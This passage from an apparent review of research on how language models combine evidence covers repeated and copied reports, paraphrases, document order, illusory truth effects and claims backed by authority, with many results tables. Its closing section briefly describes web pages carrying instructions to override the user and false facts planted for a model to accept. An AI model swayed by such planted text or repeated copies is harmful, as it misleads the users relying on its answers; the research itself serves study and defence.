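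The fourth row covers cases such as three reporters who each telephone the same museum clerk. Each may mishear, so a second call gives some protection against a mistake in the first, but no number of calls will correct an error by the clerk. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for such reports, each right 65% of the time. They measured dependence as the correlation between one report being right and another from the same source being right. Three agreeing reports are worth 3 single reports when the correlation is 0, about 1.7 when it is 0.3, about 1.3 when it is 0.6, and exactly 1 when it is 1. The table's figure comes from applying the same method to reports that are right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3. Together these reports favour Monday by about 6 to 1.

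There is also a ceiling on what one source can yield. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derives it for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, where *m* reports with correlation ρ between their errors are worth

m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

independent reports. As *m* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. Bara then had a small language model read invented company memos and estimate revenue, many times per memo. The model tended to make the same mistakes each time, and by his figures even an unlimited number of readings of one memo would be worth only about 1.2 single readings. When he pooled 32 readings as if they were independent, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true revenue in 26% of cases, compared with 94% for one reading.

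All these calculations require knowing where the reports came from, and Bara proves that text alone can't supply this. Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and two reports support it, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. The probability that the claim is true is 0.70 if one report is a copy of the other, but about 0.845 if they are independent. A reader sees the same two texts in both cases, so any single probability they assign must be off by at least 0.072 in one of them.

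The theorem limits what we can reasonably expect of a language model. If the prompt gives no information about where reports came from, a model that gives paraphrases and independent reports equal weight may be doing about as well as possible. It is harder to justify giving paraphrases more weight than independent reports, or ignoring a plain statement that several reports have one source.

### Majorities of passages in 2023

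The early evidence concerns majorities. Xie and colleagues, whose written passages easily displaced stored answers when unopposed, also varied how many passages supported each side. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA, which is the share of stored answers among replies that took a side. The results are now mostly of historical interest because the closed models are versions from early 2023.

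| Model | 0 for stored answer, 2 against | 1 for, 2 against | 1 for, 1 against | 2 for, 2 against | 2 for, 1 against | 2 for, 0 against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% | 99.8% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% | 89.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 32.5% | 52.3% | 63.0% | 80.4% | 99.2% |
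| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 83.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% | 96.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 29.5% | 45.9% | 56.2% | 74.6% | 98.6% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 75.7% | 87.7% | 99.1% |

Models generally favor the answer that more passages support, as Xie and colleagues conclude, but the share of passages on each side doesn't fully explain the answers. With two contrary passages in the prompt, adding one passage for the stored answer raised GPT-4's ratio from 8.9% to 50.3%. When the prompt had one passage on each side, adding a second supporting passage raised the ratio by 26 percentage points, while adding a second contrary passage lowered it by 15.

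Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Some of it is defensible, because a stored belief is itself a reason to favour one side. If the odds are 9 to 1 before reading, two equally strong and opposed reports should leave them at 9 to 1. The change when each side goes from one passage to two is harder to defend. The extra pair should also cancel out, but the ratio rose in seven of the eight models, including a 20-point rise for ChatGPT.

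Some of these passages came from Wikipedia, edited so that the correct answer could be worked out from them, and ChatGPT made up others to balance the numbers. They were neither copies nor independent confirmations. The design doesn't separate the number of passages from the variety of their wording, so the results don't show whether paraphrases of one passage would have worked just as well.

### Paraphrases against distinct documents

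Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, made that comparison. His data set, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 documents, or about nine per question. GPT-4o wrote the questions, which span 95 topics and include whether caffeine improves long-term memory and whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Naphade turned each question into two opposite statements, searched Google for both, and collected the top ten results for each. Language models labelled each document as supporting yes, no or neither. He dropped the neutral documents and 313 questions that lacked documents on one side. From each remaining document, he kept only the paragraph most similar to the question, without the web address or date.

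When four models received all the documents on a question, from both sides, they changed 10.4% to 21.5% of their answers. Their answers agreed with the majority of documents 68% to 73% of the time.

The repetition test used 200 random questions and showed the model up to ten documents per question, all opposing its first answer. In one condition the documents were distinct, and in the other they were rewordings of a single document. A GPT-4o model wrote the rewordings, with instructions to preserve the meaning. The table also gives the average number of documents needed to flip the answer, counting only the questions on which it flipped.

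| Model | Flips, distinct documents | Flips, paraphrases | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

(Naphade lists the Gemini model as "Gemini-2.5-FL". This is probably Flash-Lite, since he names Gemini 2.5 Flash separately as one of the models that labelled the documents.)

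Paraphrases flipped more answers than distinct documents in every model, by 6 to 12 points, but more of them were needed to do so. For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents were more effective when the prompt contained only one or two, and paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. The higher averages in the last column fit this pattern, although they may partly reflect harder questions on which only paraphrases changed the answer.

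The effect weakened when the prompt began with one document on each side. Models then needed more evidence to change their answers and changed them less often. Additional paraphrases quickly lost influence, while distinct documents kept more of it, but only Llama-3.1-70B showed this difference consistently. For smaller models, paraphrases still had more influence on average in some conditions.

### The argument that models follow heuristics

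Naphade concludes that language models are "heuristic aggregators", which combine documents by surface features and do not weigh their content. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A model that combined documents by their meaning would value independence, because distinct sources carry more information than one source reworded.
2. Models changed their answers more often for rewordings of one document than for distinct documents.
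3. Models therefore do not combine documents by their meaning.
4. They must instead rely on simple cues, such as how often words recur and where they appear.

Step 1 is sound if the documents are otherwise alike, but ordinary web pages vary widely. The labelling models graded three quarters of GroupQA's documents as weak. One document labelled "no" on whether diamond mining helps local economies is a bibliography entry for an article about livelihoods in rural Liberia. Some distinct documents may also share a source, as many of the news articles in Metales and colleagues' sample did.

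The sets of paraphrases and distinct documents may also have differed in size, which matters for step 2. GroupQA has an average of 4.5 "yes" documents and 4.7 "no" documents per question, so many questions would have run out of distinct documents well before ten, while GPT-4o could write as many paraphrases as the test required. If the paraphrase sets were larger, the models had more chances to flip in that condition. This could produce a gap of several points even if each paraphrase was no more persuasive than a distinct document, and it would also explain why paraphrases had the larger effect only in longer prompts. Matching the number of documents for each question would show whether set size explains the gap.

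Steps 3 and 4 leave out the possibility that a model might understand the documents but mistake rewordings for separate reports. Since Naphade removed the web addresses, little in the prompt would have corrected the mistake. Under Bara's theorem, a model can be excused for treating the two kinds of set alike, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer the paraphrases. So the conclusion depends on whether the preference is real. Even if it is, word frequency remains a conjectured explanation, because Naphade acknowledges that he did not examine what happens inside the models.

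One objection is that a language model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents were mostly unaltered web text. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* showed that machine-written passages can overlap more with the wording of a question, and relevance makes text more persuasive. But Naphade's results give some reason to doubt that this explains the gap. When the prompt contains a single document, nothing is repeated, and the conditions differ only in whether the text is an original or a paraphrase. Originals did better there, at least for Llama-3.1-70B. If machine-written style were a large advantage, it should have appeared with the first paraphrase. Paraphrasing each distinct document once would be a cleaner control, because both sets would then be machine-written.

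Another objection is that the model may simply have been following instructions when it flipped. When Naphade asked for probabilities, he told the model to answer "based only on the information provided". If every document supports the same answer, a model that obeys should give that answer after reading one document, and more documents should make no difference. By that standard, the errors are the failures to flip. But the instruction for yes-or-no answers was only "Answer Yes or No", and the flip rates appear to come from those answers, since Naphade defines a flip as a reversal of the generated answer. Paraphrases and distinct documents were also tested with the same instruction, so it cannot easily explain a difference between them. The objection is therefore stronger against his probability results than against that comparison.

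Naphade also argues that reasoning doesn't correct the tendency, because prompting for step-by-step reasoning moved the average probability by less than half a percentage point. His prompt asked for this reasoning after the model had already answered. The result shows that reasoning afterward seldom changed a model's answer, but models might have answered differently if they had reasoned first.

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran more than ten million trials on twelve models and found that successive messages together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Such discounting is appropriate when reports may overlap, but the finding doesn't establish that models discount the right ones.

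### Copies and stated origins

Metales and colleagues avoid several of GroupQA's difficulties by writing all the reports themselves and fixing their number. They used 80 false claims about invented people, on which a model can have no stored belief, and attributed the reports to invented news outlets. Four models judged each claim true or false. Without a report, they accepted at most 1% of the claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at almost the same rates as false ones throughout, so their judgments depended almost entirely on the reports.

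| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 copies from one outlet | 3 differently worded reports | 3 copies and a note that they share one source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

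The two smaller models clearly treated word-for-word copies as confirmation. Llama 3.2 almost always rejected a claim after one report but usually accepted it after two reprints were added. When phi4 could answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of claims after one report and 4% after three copies, so at least in phi4 the effect was not caused by forcing a choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of claims after one report, which left almost no room for an increase. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant.

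Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Prompt length does not explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% of claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. The named sources also affected acceptance. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. When the copies carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell to 50% and phi4's to 55%, possibly because identical text from three rival newsrooms looks suspicious.

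The judge models showed no general preference for repeated wording over varied wording. Llama 3.2 accepted more claims after identical copies, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more after differently worded reports, and phi4 showed no significant difference. On false claims about familiar facts, which the judges had the knowledge to contradict, varied wording was at least as effective as repeated wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 6% of these claims without a report, 31% after three identical copies and 51% after three differently worded reports. The figures were 6%, 16% and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 7%, 24% and 25% for phi4. The differently worded reports restated a claim without giving different reasons for it, so they are closer to GroupQA's paraphrases than to its distinct documents. The results still count against a simple rule that models believe a claim more when the same words are repeated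 more often.

The last column of the table shows whether models use information about origin when they have it. If three reports are reprints of one story, acceptance should return to the level for one report, which was 6% for Llama 3.2, 21% for phi4, 93% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This did not happen for any of the models. The note about the reports' shared origin barely changed acceptance in the two smaller models. Acceptance in Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to zero, and the model also rejected all the true claims about invented people, so it evidently treated the note as a warning against the story. A plain table of each report's outlet and original source, with no statement that the reports counted as one, had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro and reduced acceptance to 49% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% in Llama 3.2. *What Counts as Evidence?*, which covers 13 models, likewise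 found that models that recognised a shared origin did not always use it.

Telling a model to count each source once can also increase its error. Shao and colleagues showed four models six reports from two sources and told them how reliable and how interdependent the reports were, so every case had a correct probability. They measured error as the average squared distance from that probability. When the reports were independent given the truth, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases, and their error rose by 0.044. The rule adds almost exactly that much error by discarding good reports, which implies that both models had been close to the correct answer before the instruction. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule in only 165 of the 744 cases, but its error fell by 0.014. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction raised error by 0.030 when the reports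 were independent and lowered it by 0.030 when reports from the same source were pure copies.

Removing the copies before the model reads them makes an instruction unnecessary. Metales and colleagues tried this in a simulated news stream, where a model judged which claims another model should learn. Showing the judge only one report from each detected group of copies reduced the copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the judge, and the true claims it accepted by at most 4.2 points. But the copies must first be detected, and their text-matching detector found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second test, based on how many new names and figures a later report contains, caught between 81% and 91% of the machine rewordings. It caught only 17% of the articles in which journalists had drawn on a common source,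 because journalists usually add their own details.

Bara had the same problem with a program that groups reports by text similarity. Changing how the reports were written shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of true sources shifted it by 0.04.

### The illusory truth effect in people and models

Naphade compares his result to the illusory truth effect, the psychological finding that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977. They had college students rate 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements recurred across sessions and others appeared only once. The students gave the recurring statements higher ratings, whether the statements were true or false. Fazio and colleagues reported in *Knowledge Does Not Protect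 Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that the effect occurs even when a statement contradicts what people already know.

The usual explanation is fluency, meaning that a familiar statement is easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Familiarity can also make people like something more or think it more important, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. If repetition raises every kind of rating, a higher truth rating isn't evidence that it affects judgments of truth in particular. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) point out in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* that most studies of people have not separated the two effects.

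Bouleimen and colleagues tested how repeating a statement affects the ratings that four small models give it. Each model played a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts, and chose whether to comment on, share or ignore each post. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The researchers did this for 100 statements with varying feeds, and collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones, after allowing for differences between statements and feeds.

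| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues find an illusory truth effect in Gemma, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than any of its other ratings. They classify Qwen's pattern as mere exposure, since its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, which fits neither account well. Repetition had no effect on GPT-5 nano's truth ratings and slightly lowered its interest ratings. Griffin and colleagues (2023) had found an effect specific to truth in text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, so the result doesn't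 carry over to all later models, even those from the same developer.

The distinction matters to anyone who wants a model to simulate human psychology, which was the purpose of the study, but it matters less to someone relying on a model's answers. Qwen's truth ratings rose by a full point on a seven-point scale, slightly more than Gemma's. Qwen also rated the statement as more important, but that doesn't make the higher truth rating any less misleading to a reader.

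Differences between the surrounding feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, nearly the same as differences between the statements themselves. Repetition, the kind of rating and the choice of model together accounted for 6.4%.

The design also doesn't show how much of the effect came from repetition, because the repeated statement had appeared five times and the comparison statements not at all. A single appearance might have produced much of the increase. GroupQA does vary the number of documents, but its only measure is the model's answer, so it can't separate an effect on judgments of truth from a general effect of familiarity. Hasher and colleagues' students had to rely on memory after two weeks, whereas the models still had every earlier appearance of a statement in their prompts when they rated it. A similar pattern of ratings in people and models could therefore have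 quite different causes.

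## The order of evidence in the prompt

A prompt has to list its documents in some order, even when the order is arbitrary. Suppose one page gives Tuesday as the museum's closing day and another gives Monday. Swapping the pages doesn't change the evidence, so it shouldn't change the answer. This standard, called order invariance, follows from the odds arithmetic for combining reports, because multiplying and dividing by the same numbers gives the same result in any order.

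Order sometimes carries information. Search engines put the pages they rate most relevant at the top, an archive may file its notices by date, and a user's second statement may correct the first. When the prompt makes such an arrangement clear, a model has good reason to treat earlier and later evidence differently.

Text order can also differ from the order of the events a text describes. If a notice from March gives Tuesday and one from June gives Monday, the June notice is newer wherever it appears in the prompt. A model that answers Monday in both orders may be following the dates, while a model that always gives the last notice's answer is following the text order. An experiment that shows the notices only in date order can't separate the two effects, so *What Counts as Evidence?* measured both in its 13 models.

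The document nearest the question is the first one if the question comes before the documents, and the last one if it comes after them. When the question comes first, an apparent preference for the first document could therefore be a preference for whichever document is nearest the question.

The basic test is to show a model two conflicting passages in both orders. The model shows primacy if it gives the answer from whichever passage comes first, and recency if it gives the answer from whichever comes last. If it gives the same answer both times, something other than order determined the answer. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measures preferences between languages this way, counting a preference only when it is the same in both orders. By that count, Gemma 3 4B chose English over Russian 71 times and Russian over English 4 times.

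### Two opposed passages

Xie and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2023, with one passage supporting the model's stored answer and one contradicting it. The table gives the memorization ratio for each order.

| Model | PopQA, supporting passage first | PopQA, contrary passage first | StrategyQA, supporting passage first | StrategyQA, contrary passage first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
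| ChatGPT | 46.7% | 40.1% | 59.5% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 62.7% | 73.6% | 70.5% |
| PaLM2 | 38.6% | 72.2% | 43.6% | 76.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 33.3% | 82.8% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

ChatGPT favoured the first passage and PaLM2 strongly favoured the last, while order barely affected GPT-4. Llama2-7B showed the largest effect on PopQA, where moving its supporting passage from first to last raised the ratio by almost 50 points. On StrategyQA's reasoning questions, the same model's ratio changed by only 2 points.

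These figures also affect how to read the same study's results on majorities. With one passage on each side in random order, Llama2-7B had a memorization ratio of 58.4% on PopQA. This is close to the average of 33.3% and 82.8%, so what looks like a mild preference for stored answers may come from averaging over the two orders. Shuffling balances an order effect across a data set but does not remove it from individual answers.

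In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) ran a larger test on newer models, using 920 yes-or-no health questions from the HealthContradict benchmark. Each question comes with two web pages, one that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. The pages are ordinary consumer writing, such as a warning that vaping can cause "popcorn lung" and a claim that vaping is harmless. The next table explains the short codes for the study's five conditions and gives the average accuracy of the six models.

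| Code | Documents in the prompt | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NC (no context) | None | 82.4% |
| CC (correct context) | Correct page | 91.6% |
| IC (incorrect context) | Incorrect page | 42.5% |
| CIC (correct-first conflicting) | Correct page, then incorrect page | 82.5% |
| ICC (incorrect-first conflicting) | Incorrect page, then correct page | 71.4% |

The CIC and ICC prompts contain the same two pages, yet average accuracy differs by 11 points. With the correct page first, the models did about as well as with no documents at all. With the incorrect page first, they would have done better without either page. (The comparison with NC is a little loose, because that prompt asked for an answer from the model's own knowledge and the others asked for one from the context.)

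Reversing the order of the pages changed 18.6% of answers on average, with a range of 11.4% to 25.2% across models. Han and colleagues call these changes flips, meaning that the answer differs between the two orders. Elsewhere in the literature, a flip is a departure from the model's stored answer.

Because every answer is yes or no, a changed answer must be right in one order and wrong in the other. If a model is right only when the correct page comes first, it gave the first page's answer both times. If it is right only when the correct page comes last, it gave the last page's answer both times. The shares of questions in these two groups add up to the rate of changed answers and differ by the accuracy gap, so both can be calculated from the published figures. For Phi-4, the rate is 25.2% and the gap is 19.3 points. Half their sum is about 22%, the share of questions on which it gave the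 first page's answer both times.

| Model | Accuracy, CIC | Accuracy, ICC | Answers changed | Sided with first page | Sided with last page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% | 11.8% | 4.7% |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% | 22.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% | 15.9% | 0.7% |
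| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% | 6.7% | 4.7% |

In Qwen3-8B, nearly every change favoured the first page. Order affected Qwen3.5-9B least, and its accuracy gap of 2.1 points between the two orders is not statistically significant. But one in nine of its answers still changed. These changes ran almost equally in both directions, so they mostly cancelled out, and a comparison of average accuracy alone would have missed them.

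A model can give an answer with near certainty even when that answer depends on the order of two pages. In an example from Han and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, and the benchmark's answer is yes. The model gave "yes" a probability of 1.000 when the correct page came first and 0.000 when it came last. The pages hardly justify certainty either way, since a careful reader could accept both. The "correct" one states that workouts raise protective HDL cholesterol and reduce triglycerides, and the "incorrect" one states that exercise doesn't directly lower cholesterol but strengthens the heart.

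Across all questions, average confidence fell by only about one percentage point when the incorrect page moved to the front. Han and colleagues therefore trained a separate program to predict when a model would be confidently wrong, and had the system decline to answer the riskiest questions. In the ICC condition, accuracy on the remaining questions was 3.6 to 14.4 points higher than when the system declined questions based on confidence alone, and the gain grew as the system answered fewer questions. However, they trained the program separately for each condition, and a working system would not know whether the correct page came first or last, since its task is to find out which page is correct. Asking each question in both orders would not require knowing this, though it would require a second run. If the answers differed, that would show that the order had mattered.

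The results cover models of 4 to 14 billion parameters that had to answer in a single word. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, Han and colleagues turned off the mode in which the model reasons before answering, so the results don't show whether reasoning would change the outcome. The prompts also placed the question before the pages, so the first page was always next to the question. The design therefore can't separate the advantage of coming first from the advantage of being next to the question.

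GroupQA puts the question in the same place. To test order, Naphade gave models one document on each side of a contested question. Models were more likely to keep their original answer when the document that agreed with it came first. The difference for Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5%, much smaller than most of the gaps on health questions. Naphade recommends shuffling retrieved documents to reduce the expected bias. That would stop any one side from benefiting systematically, but each user would still get an answer that another shuffle might have reversed, as Llama2-7B's 58.4% illustrates.

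### Longer prompts

Prompts with more than two documents also have a middle, a position that *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2024) made famous. The test gave models a question and many passages, one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position in the prompt. *Lost at the End* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy in models with 13 billion parameters or more followed a U-shaped curve, high when the passage was at the start or end and lower in between. Llama-2-7B showed only a recency effect, with higher accuracy when the passage was near the end.

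This test measures whether a model uses the one helpful passage, not which of two conflicting passages it accepts. The two problems can overlap, because a model that overlooks a contrary passage will keep its stored answer. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) reports such a case. The researchers inserted a single sentence at different depths in long texts and asked GPT-4 Turbo to recall it. The model scored 68.2% on a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco, which differed from what it had probably learned in training. Once the text passed 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), its failures increased at every depth except the very top and bottom. It scored 93.7% on a sentence about a place called Thornfield Hollow, with only scattered errors. Position may matter more when the text conflicts with what the model learned in training, although the two sentences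 also differed in other ways.

Later work complicates the U-shaped curve. Liu, Gu and colleagues tested systems that answer questions about a photograph using Wikipedia passages. For each question, they built three prompts of ten passages, one containing the answer and nine wrong ones that a search program had ranked highly. The prompts differed only in the position of the answer passage. The table shows accuracy on one question set for three sizes of the same model.

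| Model | Answer passage first | Middle | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 40.7% | 26.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 32.3% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 47.8% | 40.5% | 37.3% |

Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each tested on two question sets, all scored 16 to 26 points higher when the passage with the answer came first than when it came last. In only one of these six combinations did accuracy rise again as the passage moved towards the end, and then by just a few points. The largest model had a smaller gap between first and last, mainly because it made better use of later passages.

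In many of its errors, the model took its answer from the wrong passage. For example, when asked who operates Dresden's main railway station, it named the operator of the Munich underground, which appeared in a passage about Munich near the front. The correct answer was in the last passage. The share of errors that repeated something found only in a wrong passage rose from 30% when the answer passage came first to 57% when it came last. So the model was often choosing between rival answers, much as in the two-passage tests, although nobody wrote these passages to contradict one another.

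Liu, Gu and colleagues also tested the effect of a second passage containing the answer. They used 240 questions for which the search had found two such passages. The two nearly always came from the same Wikipedia article, so the second was closer to a repetition than to independent confirmation.

| Places of the answer passages | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| First only | 50.8% |
| First and last | 53.8% |
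| Middle only | 37.5% |
| Last only | 34.6% |
| Middle and last | 41.7% |

One passage containing the answer at the front of the prompt did better than two further back. When the first passage contained the answer, adding a second gained 3 points, too few to distinguish from chance. Studies of repetition that add copies at the end of a prompt may therefore underestimate the effect those copies would have at the front.

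The loss may be smaller in ordinary use than these gaps suggest, because search programs often rank the right passage near the top. For 254 questions whose answer passage was already in the top ten, moving it to the front raised accuracy from 47.6% to 50.8%, a difference that could again be due to chance. The researchers also did not check which questions the models could answer without the passages. They expect this ability would shrink a position effect, since a model that doesn't use the passages can't be affected by their order.

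None of these prompts held more than 20 passages, but recent models accept much longer prompts. *Not All Needles Are Found* extends tests of finding inserted facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2. It starts from the premise that reliability still varies significantly with how information is spread through a large body of text. Its benchmark scores literal extraction of a fact separately from inferences that depend on it, because a model could succeed at one and fail at the other.

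Models also tend not to report conflicts in long texts. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, placed three mutually exclusive statements in long documents and varied their position, repetition and layout. The models almost always chose one statement and gave no sign of uncertainty. Kurfalı (2026) calls this conflict blindness and distinguishes it from hallucination, in which nothing in the text supports the answer. Because the answer does have support in conflict blindness, a reader who checks it may find the supporting sentence and stop checking. Models may still be able to recognise a conflict when asked. When Naphade tested models for this directly, they detected contradictions among documents in about 90% of cases.

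### A result without primacy

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, found no preference for early documents once they shuffled the document order. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B ten retrieved documents per question. To estimate how much each document contributed to the answer, they removed documents in many combinations and recomputed the probability of the answer's words each time. The estimate approximates a Shapley value, a document's average contribution over all the combinations it could join.

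When the documents appeared in the search program's order, the early ones contributed more, possibly because of their relevance rather than their position. On PopQA, the top-ranked document was relevant to the question more than 80% of the time, so a model that attended only to content would also draw on it most. Shuffling the documents removed the link between rank and position, and contributions were then even across the prompt in all three models.

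Randl and colleagues suggest that their prompts were short enough for the models to process completely. Their documents averaged between roughly 50 and 90 words, so ten came to 500 to 900. But Naphade found primacy with just two GroupQA paragraphs, which average 384 words each and so total nearly 800, so length alone can't explain the difference. His effect was small, though, and Randl and colleagues' experiment, with 100 or 200 questions per data set, could easily have missed one of that size.

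The tasks also differed. Randl and colleagues did not select documents that contradict one another, so a shuffled prompt might contain one useful document and nine that offered no competing answer. They also put the question after the documents, whereas Naphade and Han and colleagues put it before them. If being near the question helps a document, the layout Randl and colleagues used would have favored the last document, offsetting a preference for the first. None of these studies moved the question while keeping everything else the same, which would be an easy way to test this explanation.

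Differences between models don't resolve the disagreement. Liu, Gu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues that found stronger position effects in Qwen 2.5 7B than in the Llama 3 family, but Randl and colleagues found none in three models, including Qwen 2.5 7B. Position effects are better understood as depending on both the model and the prompt format.

### Proposed causes

Liu, Gu and colleagues tested several explanations for primacy in their own systems. To check whether passages benefit from being near the image, they removed it and kept the same questions and passages. The gap between first and last place in Qwen2.5-VL-7B grew from 16.5 to 22.6 points. When they instead moved the image behind the passages, the gap was 18.6 points. An earlier version of their paper claimed that images amplify primacy by a factor of 2.2 to 4.5. Reviewers pointed out that the comparison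 had changed the question set along with the image, and the team withdrew the claim after running the matched test.

They also tested whether the model prefers the passage most similar to the question, which a search program normally puts first. To separate similarity from position, they put the answer passage last and reversed the other nine, so that the least similar passage came first. The model still favored the first passage. Among the errors that copied from a wrong passage, 73 used this least similar passage and 7 used the most similar one.

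The advantage of the first place may come from attention, the operation by which a model gives different weights to earlier words as it computes the next one. Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that models put a great deal of weight on the first few tokens of a text. Both Naphade and Liu, Gu and colleagues mention this as a possible source of the advantage, but neither study examined attention. The first tokens of these prompts also belong to an instruction or a question, not to the first document, so a further step is needed to explain how the advantage reaches the document. Nor can attention to the first tokens fully explain the results for PaLM2 and Llama2-7B, which favoured the last passage on PopQA.

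Training data may also explain why models favor the first passage. Developers often teach models to follow instructions using examples that contain a single passage or have the answer in the top one, and a model could learn from these to rely on the first passage. Nelson Liu and colleagues found their U-shaped curve in two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model, MPT-30B, one with instruction training and one without. This is evidence against instruction training as the origin of the curve in that model, but it doesn't settle whether such training causes the much stronger primacy in *Lost at the End*. *Lost at the End* describes the explanation as consistent with its results but does not test it. A test would require training copies of one base model on examples that differ only in the position of the answer passage.

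Models may also have learned to trust search rank. If the first result is usually the best, relying on it is sensible and does harm only when the order is arbitrary. The results with reversed passages don't rule this out, because such a model would trust the first passage whatever it contained. Randl and colleagues' results with shuffled documents fit the idea less well. Their prompt described the documents as "ranked from highest to lowest relevance", and they print no other wording for the shuffled condition. If that line stayed in place, the models had an explicit reason to favour the first document and still did not. Naphade, and Han and colleagues, did not mention rank in their prompts, yet their models favoured what came first. A direct test would keep the documents and their order fixed and change only whether the prompt calls the order ranked or random. Any primacy that comes from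 trust in rank should shrink when the prompt calls the order random.

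## Claims attributed to an authority

A claim can also sway a model because of who is said to support it. In the museum example, the claim that the museum closes on Mondays could have any of the following kinds of backing.

| Backing | Example | What would justify following it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkable authority | A page that the search program fetched from the museum's own website, with its address | The museum sets its own hours, and anyone can check the address |
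| Authority label | "According to the verified source, the museum closes on Mondays." | Knowing who attached the label and what they checked |
| Expertise claimed by the user | "I'm an expert on museums, and I'm pretty sure it closes on Mondays." | Knowing that the user really is an expert |
| Instruction | "For this conversation, treat Monday as the closing day." | The user's or developer's right to direct the model |

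A model that answers "Monday" after the instruction has obeyed it, so its answer doesn't show which evidence it treats as credible. Developers train models to rank instructions by who gives them, so that instructions on a web page can't override the user's. But Kumar and Chopra (2026) point out in *Authority Bias in Language Models* that this training doesn't determine which factual claims a model accepts. A model could refuse a page's instruction to ignore the user and still accept the false opening hours on that page.

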